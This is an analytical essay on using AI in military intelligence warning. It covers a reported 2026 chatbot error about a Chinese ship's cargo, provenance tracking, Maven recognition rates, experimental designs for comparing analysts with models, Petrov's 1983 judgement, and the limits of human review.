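A warning that cites a model's test results needs to include the date of the tests. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which data drift made machine-learning models worse over time in 91 percent of cases, so a good test result from two years ago may justify only modest confidence.

British analysts would already be familiar with this, because their current standards grew out of an intelligence failure that did not involve AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. Using an AI model adds another step at which such limits can be lost before the warning is written.

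### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and that a chatbot had helped produce it.

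The error was in the chatbot's claim about what a ship was carrying at that moment, not in a predictive model's estimate of the probability of a future attack. The case is still relevant because the error spread at the reporting stage, which a predictive model's warning must also pass through.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

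Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

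The whole account rests on CNN's unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the move to intercept the ship to four of them, but the boarding party and the aircraft to only two. Ynetnews attributes all of it to four. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's request for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's opinion of what China would have done. Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but that doesn't confirm it.

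They even differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot put the evidence together. The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave the chatbot the signals intelligence, whereas Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* quotes CNN as reporting that the chatbot combined the material. If the analyst chose the evidence, the chatbot misread it. If the chatbot searched for the evidence, it also made the selection, and the analyst may never have seen the originals.

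CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

### Checks that came too late

The simplest check was to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest and ask someone who knew the goods what they were for. Either nobody did this before the report went out, or whoever did it missed the error. Likewise, either no second analyst reviewed the report, or the reviewer missed the error.

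Another check was to consider how rare such a cargo is. Suppose one ship in 10,000 in the region carries nuclear weapons components, and the chatbot always recognises them but also wrongly reports them on one in every 200 ships without them. It would flag about 50 ships wrongly for each one it flagged correctly, so a flagged ship would have only about a 2 percent chance of carrying the components, which ODNI calls "almost no chance". The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make the claim more plausible, but the report would have needed to state them.

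Officials eventually examined the evidence, which probably prevented the boarding. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. But by then people had spent hours or days acting on the report, and a commander with a boarding party ready is under pressure to go ahead. Examining the evidence before the report circulated would have been easier and safer.

The standard format probably made this less likely. Officers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, and until recently a person had to spend some time writing each one. AI can now produce the same format in seconds. The officials in the British exercise were suspicious of AI findings, but they knew AI was involved. They were also more willing to trust AI to identify things than to explain causes, and the chatbot's mistake was in identifying something.

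### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people and machines did to it. A useful record for the ship would have traced the claim about nuclear components through each step.

| Step | What to record | What a reader could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | The manifest, its origin and date | Whether it lists nuclear components |
| Chatbot's analysis | The tool and version, the question, the documents it used | Which document supports the claim |
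| Analyst's review | Who accepted the answer and what they compared it with | Whether anyone read the originals |
| AI formatting | The text before and after | Whether the wording became more certain |
| Release | Who approved it and when | Whether a second person checked it |

If the chatbot invented the identification, a reader tracing the nuclear claim backwards would have found it in the final report, the draft and the chatbot's answer, but in none of the documents the chatbot used, which would have been a reason to stop. If the chatbot misread a real document, the reader could have used the record to find the passage, and someone who knew the goods could have corrected the mistake.

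The software has to make this record automatically. If an analyst asks a chatbot where its answer came from, the chatbot may name a document that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the answer. A log of the files it opened is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the answer follows from them. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that language models for intelligence work must cite sources accurately enough for analysts to verify the information.

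A general label such as "AI assisted in this report" would have helped less. It might have prompted an earlier check, but it wouldn't have shown whether AI had corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. Once most reports carry the label, readers will probably stop noticing it, as analysts do with frequent false alarms. It could also lead commanders to dismiss good warnings, just as the West Point cadets often rejected correct advice. A label on the specific claim, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has confirmed it," would avoid most of these problems.

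The label also has to stay with the claim when other people reuse it. If a second office repeats the claim in its daily summary and a third office cites that summary, a link from each copy to the original would show that all three reports depend on one chatbot answer.

Provenance can't show that a claim is true. The rail-yard informant may be lying, and a perfect record would only show who reported the lie and when. Secrecy also limits who can read the record. A ship's captain, for example, may not have clearance to see an intercepted message. With the layered reports that Hughes and colleagues propose, the captain would read that one unconfirmed source supports the claim, and someone with clearance would check the annex.

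### When AI writes most of the report

The Chinese ship report formally had a human author, who asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report. But AI supplied the main conclusion and then helped write it up, so the analyst's review was the only human contribution that could have caught the error.

One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community since AI tools became common. Veteran officials also said that AI was increasing the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts might trust it too readily, a form of automation bias. These accounts don't show how often AI-written reports are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often than reports people write alone. The officials' own age may also influence their view of younger colleagues.

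The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, TechRadar reports. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the platform as a way to "conduct deep research" and "format documents". The analyst used AI for much the same tasks, though it isn't known whether the tool was GenAI.mil. The 1.3 million figure counts people who could produce a convincing report this way, but most of them don't write intelligence.

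Officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders use it in operations. A sensible rule would depend on what the reader may do with the information. Software could send out a nightly count of vehicles at a barracks without anyone reading it first, if readers know that no one has and a wrong count would lead only to another photograph. A person needs to read the evidence behind a claim that could lead an armed party to board a foreign ship.

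The writer of a report can't always foresee how others will use it. The vehicle count may become the main reason for an air strike. Someone needs to check the evidence again before an operation begins, even if an analyst checked it before publication. Hughes and colleagues warn that manual corroboration can use up the time that AI saved. But this second check need only cover the few claims without which the commander would call off the operation. For the Chinese ship, the only such claim was about its cargo.

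## Measuring whether the analyst and model do better together

Someone has to spend time checking every alert a model raises, just as they would a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo. An agency that pays for both the software and the people who check it needs to know whether they give better warning together than either would alone. Most published figures on military AI measure something else, usually speed.

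### Four meanings of "efficient"

An official who calls a system efficient may mean that fewer people can do the same work, that each item takes less time, that warnings arrive earlier, or that more judgements are right. Any of these can be true without the others. If software cuts the time an analyst needs to examine an image from ten minutes to two, the agency can employ a fifth as many analysts or examine five times as many images, but neither change makes the analysts' judgements more accurate.

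| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer staff | A count of everyone who does the work with and without the software, including contractors, for the same output and quality |
| Less time per item | The time for the whole task, including checks and corrections, on comparable items |
| Earlier warning | The time from the delivery of the warning to the attack, at the same rate of false alarms |
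| Better judgements | The share of right answers on cases with known outcomes, compared with people who lack the software |

Most published figures measure time or volume. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted 40 percent more imagery in a year using computer vision. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute. According to GZERO Media (2026), the US military's main AI platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. GZERO Media also warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding, so the gain in speed may have weakened judgement.

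Faster processing brings earlier warning only if processing caused the delay. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech he gave as NGA's director, Whitworth (2025) said the time the agency's models take to process data had improved by 80 percent in a year. Suppose an image reaches an analyst six hours after the satellite takes it, and the model accounts for ten minutes of that. An 80 percent cut brings the warning forward by eight minutes. If the image then waits overnight for someone to open it, the cut brings no benefit.

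A few seconds can sometimes change a decision. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes a farmer who walked across a field that US forces were about to strike. The software detected him very quickly, while people took about 40 seconds to notice him, and the forces called off the strike in time. The case shows what the software can do, but a single success doesn't show how many people in the same position it failed to detect.

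### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, software that puts data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the Corps reportedly matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

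Probasco gives no source for the comparison and doesn't specify what "performance" means. It could be the number of targets, the time per target or the share of targets that were valid. The Corps shared data from the system and gave the researchers access to its training events, so a figure that is favorable to the Corps may well have come from the Corps itself.

The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 are the people inside the Corps's cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone whose work supported the cell in Iraq. At least 21 companies also supported the Corps. They helped build the software, and their engineers worked alongside soldiers during exercises. The Corps was also firing at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was hunting real enemies who hid. Satellites and networks improved a great deal in the two decades between the two cells, which would have saved staff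 even without AI.

Much of the saving may have come from putting the data in one place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven. He said that before such systems, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, software that only gathered data would let one person do the work of 33, so a saving that large wouldn't show that the AI can recognise a tank.

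Authoritative sources have since repeated the claim without adding new data. Whitworth told his audience in May 2025 that the Corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the Iraq cell. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity and quotes Probasco's passage. The Army could test the claim by giving the same exercise to two cells of 20, one with the software and one without.

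Even a well-documented result would be about targeting, not warning. A targeting cell has to find a valid target and assign a weapon to it, so finding a tank is most of the job. A warning analyst who finds the same tank still has to work out why it is there. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give a cell of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if all of them were making decisions. That may be enough time to confirm that a shape is a tank, but not to check whether it is there for an exercise the other army has announced.

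In 2024, the Corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system only a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. He also said that every 90 days, observers watch analysts agree or disagree with the software's labels for objects, and the Corps compares the results with a baseline from 2020. These records could show how much the software has improved, though analysts may be more likely to agree with a label because they see it before making their own judgment.

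### Maven's recognition rates

Another common claim is that Maven recognises objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for people. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes both figures to Bloomberg. They come from Manson's article "AI Warfare Is Already Here", which Bloomberg Businessweek published on 28 February 2024, so they are more than two and a half years old. The summary also notes that the software did worse outside deserts. An even older figure of 60 percent comes from a 2017 trial on video from a small drone, where accuracy rose to about 80 percent in just over a week, according to the trade site UAS Vision.

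Newer publications give different rates, though not necessarily for newer software. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models also had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that US forces gathered more images of Ukraine and had the algorithms retrained overnight, after which the algorithms started to find things.

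Officials have been vaguer. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy", which can't be compared with 60 percent. Lawfare reports that Maven was long exempt from public information requests and had a classified budget. *Sensing the Threat 2026*, from SCSP, the think tank that co-wrote the review of crisis prediction by Balakrishnan and colleagues, argues that computer vision is mature and that the problem is slow adoption. That may be right for change detection over familiar ground, where years of retraining have probably raised Maven's rate above 60 percent. But a model whose success rate falls by more than half in a new country needs a separate test for each kind of terrain.

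The old figures can still illustrate why it matters how people and software divide the work. Suppose one finds 60 percent of real objects and the other 84 percent, and that their misses are unrelated. If analysts look only at what the software flags, the pair finds 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent, which is worse than either alone. If both search every image and the agency keeps whatever either finds, the pair misses only 0.40 × 0.16 and so finds about 94 percent. In practice, both will struggle with the same blurred images, so neither result would be quite so extreme. Having both search every image also takes far more analyst time and brings in both sets of false alarms.

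All these figures concern finding objects. Evidence from a warning model in regular use would be better, but this survey of fielded systems does not cover Raven Sentry, the US Army's warning model in Afghanistan.

### A German experiment with 29 soldiers

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, ran what they believed was the first experiment on whether AI improves intelligence analysis. They tested deepCOM, a demonstrator they developed with the German company Aleph Alpha, where one of them worked. It summarised reports, marked names, places and dates, and answered questions in ordinary language, showing the passages it had used.

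Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned active-duty soldiers, aged 27 on average, to work with or without these functions. A technical problem excluded one person, leaving 14 with the AI and 15 with an ordinary keyword search. Everyone got the same 50 news articles about the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. All contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful, and a third had nothing to do with the attack.

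The soldiers had 30 minutes. They first answered questions such as who controlled the area, citing a source for each answer. Then they judged how likely statements were, such as that Syria would admit some responsibility, and rated their confidence. Seven experienced military analysts did the same tasks without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average, and their answers set the standard for scoring.

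| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points for factual and analytical questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Average distance from experts' probabilities (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Average distance from experts' confidence (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The 6.7-point gain is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.007$), but with so few soldiers, the published spreads are consistent with a true gain of about 2 to 12 points. The AI clearly helped with short factual questions. For questions that needed an argument, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement in probabilities was only just statistically significant by the usual test ($p = 0.047$). The soldiers with AI were no more confident than the others.

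The AI search got both trick questions wrong. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. The answer was "none", but the search named some anyway because it always found a passage that seemed to fit. The answer to the other was "nothing". This weakness matters for warning because, on most days, the right answer to "What signs are there of an attack?" is "none". Language models have improved greatly since this one, so an agency should test whether its current software still makes this mistake.

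Nitzl and colleagues also infer a "massive time saving", because the soldiers with AI took half an hour and the experts took nearly four hours. But half an hour was the time limit, and the soldiers without AI took just as long. The experiment shows that AI helped people answer more questions in a fixed time, not that it let them finish sooner. Agreement with experts is a weak test of forecasts. By 2024 anyone could look up whether Syria had admitted responsibility, so the researchers could have scored some of the probabilities against what happened.

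### Why the British laboratory struggled to test analysts

The German team needed thirty soldiers for half an hour each. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory found even tests like that hard to arrange. Its informal guide, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), explains that few people in the military are free to take part in controlled tests and that getting permission takes a long time. The tests may then produce too few results for statistical significance.

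A larger sample would not solve every problem. Many intelligence questions, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, have no answer that anyone can check. Analysts and their customers also rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Dstl had run experiments measuring analysts' speed, accuracy, word use and heart rates, but found them less helpful than it had hoped.

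It therefore turned to quicker methods, such as watching analysts at work, interviewing them and giving them questionnaires. One questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, measures how demanding people found a task. These methods can reveal why analysts have stopped using a system, which a recall figure can't. They are less reliable for showing whether the answers are right, since an analyst who approves every alert without reading it would report a light workload. Dstl warns that people may also become bored with very helpful technology and give inaccurate accounts of their own experience.

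The guide also notes that AI can shorten a decision from weeks to minutes, but that analysts then lose some of the time saved working out why the AI gave its answer. A study that measures time only until the software produces its output will miss this.

### A fair test with three arms

A fair test would compare analysts alone, the model alone, and the two together. In the 100-site example, an agency could replay past mornings, showing analysts what was known at six o'clock about all 100 sites and giving them about three hours to decide which to warn. Replaying whole mornings keeps the base rate realistic and tests whether analysts can choose which sites to examine.

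The number of mornings depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. With recall of $p_1$ in one arm and $p_2$ in another, the number of attacks each arm needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of finding one that doesn't exist. Each arm needs about 196 attacks to distinguish 80 percent recall from 90 percent. At one attack a day, that takes about 200 mornings, or 600 analyst hours for each of the two arms with people. Twenty analysts could cover both arms in 60 hours each, which helps explain why Dstl found such tests hard to arrange.

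Each analyst should work half the mornings with the model and half without, in random order, so that the better analysts don't all end up in one group. Nobody should see the same morning twice. A language model may have read about an attack during training, so a fair test can use only attacks that happened after its training data ends.

The results might look like this (the figures for the model alone, and for recall and precision with both, come from the earlier example, and the rest are invented):

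| Arm | Recall | Precision | Attacks warned at least 4 hours ahead | Analyst hours per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst alone | 45% | 35% | 30% | 2.9 |
| Model alone, low threshold | 80% | 14% | 75% | 0 |
| Model alone, high threshold | 60% | 38% | 56% | 0 |
| Both, low threshold | 72% | 42% | 62% | 2.9 |

AI raised analysts' recall from 45 to 72 percent, but the model alone at its high threshold already reaches 60 percent with similar precision. The analyst adds 12 points of recall and 4 of precision, which takes 2.9 hours a day. A study without the model-only arm would not show how much the analyst adds to the model. Compared with the model alone at its low threshold, the pair finds fewer attacks but raises far fewer false alarms.

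The table gives the share of attacks warned in time because an average lead time can mislead. Suppose one system warns of two attacks in ten, 20 hours ahead, and another warns of all ten, 8 hours ahead. The first has the longer average, but a garrison that needs four hours to prepare would be ready for two attacks with the first system and all ten with the second. Any comparison of lead times should also limit false alarms, since a system that warned every site every day would always warn in time. US Northern Command would need this sort of evidence to support its claim of "days" of warning from its GIDE experiments.

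### When a person still adds accuracy

Earlier research suggests that a model alone often does better than a person and a model together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at about 0.23 standard deviations. It was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

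The results behind the average depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Combining them tended to beat either alone when people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If people still recognised 84 percent of objects and Maven 60, this pattern would favour combining them. If an agency's software has since overtaken its analysts, their corrections might now make the results worse. The German experiment can't show whether people made the AI's results worse, because no arm tested the AI alone.

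A less accurate person can still help, provided their errors are different from the model's. Suppose an analyst and a model each estimate how many days a brigade needs before it can move. The model's typical error is $\sigma_m$, the analyst's is $\sigma_a$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight to give the analyst's estimate is

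$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a}$$

If the model is typically off by 4 days and the analyst by 6, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the analyst's estimate should get a weight of about 23 percent. The combined error is then 3.7 days, compared with 4 for the model alone. If the analyst insists on equal weights, the error rises to 4.1 days, slightly worse than the model alone. Once the correlation exceeds two thirds (4 divided by 6), the analyst's estimate should get no weight at all. The correlation could easily be that high if the analyst reads the same reports as the model or sees its answer first.

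*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a forecasting system built for a competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. Over eight months, 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 real questions, and SAGE combined their forecasts with those of statistical models, using a formula that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who could see the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data.

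This result is consistent with the meta-analysis, which also found that people do better with AI than alone. SAGE's formula also avoided the common mistake of letting each person decide how far to trust the machine. A warning team could do the same by recording the analyst's and the model's estimates and calculating the weights from past results, although it would need many more cases than most teams have.

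Language models have since become serious forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not yet happened. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters still led, but from the trend in scores the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Models released in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to whether superforecasters still lead.

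Even if models now match the best human forecasters in contests, contest questions leave out part of a warning analyst's job. Someone has already chosen the question, written it clearly and set a deadline, whereas the analyst may have to notice that a rail yard is worth asking about. An analyst may also know things that no model has read, such as what a defence attaché heard over dinner. People are most likely to improve accuracy when they have such information and form a view before seeing the model's. Without that information, adjusting a good model's number probably makes it less accurate.

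An agency can check whether its own analysts improve on the model by comparing the Brier scores of the model's estimates with those of the analysts' final estimates. Suppose analysts often raise a 12 percent estimate to 35 percent. When an attack follows, the squared error falls from 0.77 to 0.42, and when none does, it rises from 0.01 to 0.12. The increases improve the average score only if attacks follow in more than 23.5 percent of these cases, the midpoint of the two estimates. A year of these comparisons would show which analysts improve on the model and for which kinds of site.

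### When a good warning looks like a false alarm

All these scores assume that the warning doesn't change what happens next. But if a commander reinforces the garrison and the enemy calls off the attack, the record will look as if the analyst had been wrong.

Suppose the careful analyst in the 100-site example passes on 263 true alerts and 361 false ones in a year, and the response prevents a third of the 263 attacks, or about 88.

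| | What was really coming | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings followed by an attack | 263 | 175 |
| Warnings followed by no attack | 361 | 449 |
| Attacks without a warning | 102 | 102 |
| Precision | 42% | 28% |
| Recall | 72% | 63% |

The system appears to have got worse because the garrisons used its warnings to prevent attacks. If they had prevented every attack they were warned about, measured precision and recall would both be zero, and an agency that judged the system by those figures would scrap it. Dstl gives a similar example from policing. Officers use local knowledge to prevent crimes, and the prevented crimes leave no data, so crime records can't show what would have happened if the officers hadn't acted.

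Replaying mornings from before the system existed avoids the problem, since nobody acted on its warnings. An agency can also run a new model for a few months without passing on its alerts, then compare them with what happened. This is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the model works, because withholding alerts from a garrison could lead to deaths once the model has proved useful.

If there are too few troops to respond to every warning, the commander can fairly compare sites with and without patrols. For example, if five sites have equally serious warnings and there are patrols for only two, the commander could choose the two by lot. If attacks followed 42 percent of warnings at sites without a patrol and 28 percent at sites with one, patrols would seem to have prevented a third of the attacks at the sites they covered. But some insurgents may have moved to an unpatrolled site,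 which would make the patrols look more effective than they were. To detect this, analysts would have to count attacks across the whole district.

When a warning is about a large attack that may never come, the best evidence of whether it was right is usually what the other side was planning. Captured orders, intercepted messages or a defector may later show that the other side planned to attack and that reinforcements stopped it. Analysts can also score their judgements about preparations, such as whether ammunition had reached the rail yard, even if the order to attack never came.

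The same uncertainty lets supporters of a bad system claim that every false alarm was a prevented attack. When analysts issue a warning, they should therefore write down what they would expect to find if the threat is real and the response works. For the rail yard, they might expect the ammunition trains to turn back within days of the garrison's arrival. If they later find that no ammunition came and the tanks went to an exercise, they should count the warning as a false alarm.

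## Deciding who can overrule the model and who answers for the warning

If a garrison moves and no attack comes, the commander will ask who decided to send the warning, and if an attack comes without warning, an inquiry will ask who decided not to send one. These questions are easy to answer when one analyst read the evidence and signed the report, but harder when a model chose what the analyst saw and supplied the first estimate.

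The usual view is that a person should make the final decision on whether to warn. That means being able to dismiss the model's alerts and, because the model can miss attacks, to issue a warning when it has raised no alert.

### What a person can add

One argument for human oversight is that analysts know things that aren't in the data. Suppose the analyst's own side flew a secret reconnaissance mission along the border last night, and the other army moved its air-defence units in response. The model counts the moving units and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, because nobody is allowed to enter the mission in its database.

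Giving the model more data would reduce the need for analysts to overrule it, but wouldn't remove it. Language models can read attaché reports and duty logs, so much of what analysts used to add from memory could now go in automatically. If analysts keep overruling a model for the same reason, engineers should add the missing input. But agencies keep some secrets out of shared databases on purpose, and someone has to notice that a fact matters before anyone can add it. The argument for letting analysts overrule the model therefore holds, but only for analysts who have information it lacks.

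Enemy deception is another reason to keep people involved, since an enemy who understands the software can feed it misleading data. People are also easy to deceive, and enemies have been practising on them for far longer. But a cover story about an exercise may fool an analyst without affecting software that counts vehicles. Using both protects against deception because they fail for different reasons. That protection is lost if the analyst looks only at what the model flags, because the enemy then needs to fool only one of them. The risk of deception is therefore a good reason to let analysts search for themselves, but not to have them approve alerts.

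People may also cope better with events that have no precedent. Agahi (2026) argues similarly in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may detect a missile launch well but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a genuine threat. But human experts also rely on precedent. CIA analysts in 1990 had plenty of context, and it led them to expect no war. A model that detects changes from the normal pattern doesn't need data on past attacks and might flag what an expert would explain away. Unprecedented events are too rare for anyone to have measured whether people or models handle them better. Analysts can reason from causes, for example that tanks without fuel won't get far, but language models can now produce such arguments too.

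The remaining argument is about accountability, since a court martial can try an officer but not a model. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an opaque system does. Wood (2026) replies in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that we should think of the people who use such systems as being like dog handlers, who are responsible for what the dog does even though they can't see into its mind.

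The analogy works because a handler knows the dog and decides when to let it off the lead. Warning analysts often have neither that knowledge nor that control. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). On that schedule, analysts would have little time to learn one model's weaknesses before the next arrived. They also seldom choose the threshold for an alert. If responsibility follows control, analysts should answer for how well they checked an alert, and the official who set the threshold should answer for attacks that were missed because they scored below it.

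### What Stanislav Petrov knew

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly treated the alarm as false and did not report an attack. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear weapons presumably picture someone like him.

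Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars, which could have detected the missiles independently, had not confirmed them. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

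The small number of missiles was by itself strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose Petrov had at first thought an attack and a fault equally likely. If one in a hundred real first strikes would begin with only a handful of missiles, while half of all faults would look like that, then seeing so few multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.02, which lowers its probability from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

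Engineers could have programmed that reasoning and the radar check into the system, but they hadn't. The best argument for having had a person there is that Petrov could use knowledge the designers had not thought to include.

Petrov's success is weak evidence of how well human review works in general. The crew of the USS Vincennes also overruled their system, and 290 people died. An officer who tossed a coin would have made the same decision as Petrov half the time. An agency would need 29 correct decisions in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that reviewers are right at least nine times in ten. Petrov's case also tested only whether an officer would reject a false alarm. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have a perfect record so far, because no real attack has come, but would miss a real one. Petrov himself thought that colleagues with a purely military training might have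 reported an attack, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty.

### AI in nuclear warning

Current proposals would use AI to interpret warnings as well as detect launches. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other proposals would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

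Reducing false alarms would be valuable, but the remaining ones might be more dangerous. Suppose a system raises one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 1 percent of alarms are then real. If software removed nine in ten false alarms without missing the real attack, that share would rise to only about 9 percent. Because officers would see an alarm perhaps once in a lifetime, from a system with an excellent record, they would probably be more willing to believe it.

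Combining the sensors carries a different risk, because if software merges their readings into a single score, the officer may never learn that they disagree. Petrov benefited from seeing that the satellites reported missiles and the radars did not. Comparison with known missiles also has a weakness, since a new type may not match any of them. Detecting faulty sensors seems the safest of these uses because officers learn about their instruments and still judge the enemy's actions themselves.

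The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement does not settle how much AI may shape the warning a leader receives. If a president decided to launch based on an assessment that no person had checked, that would still count as a human decision.

### When the reviewer has little real control

Lack of time is the most practical objection to relying on a human reviewer. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people become supervisors as AI takes over ranking and filtering, while faster operations leave them less time to think. US targeting doctrine is also moving people toward a supervisory role. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring"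 in a revision it approved in April 2026. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Outsiders often can't tell how much time reviewers have. Keating reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, and that Maven made the barrage possible. The number of reviewers isn't public. One person working for all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds per target, while a hundred people splitting the targets would have had more than two hours for each.

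One of the 1,000 targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data in the system, though Maven's exact role remains in dispute. More time would not have helped a reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated record. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded with upgrades meant to make the system re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

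In warning, the objection that analysts have no time to check the model applies mainly to short-range threats such as rocket fire. An agency that claims it has no time to check a two-week forecast has probably not hired enough analysts.

Routine approval can happen even when there is time for review. Keating cites reports that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although as many as 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. At a 10 percent error rate, a reviewer whose own judgement is right 85 percent of the time would make fewer mistakes by approving everything. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell which identifications are likely to be wrong, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this is hard once people have seen the machine's answer.

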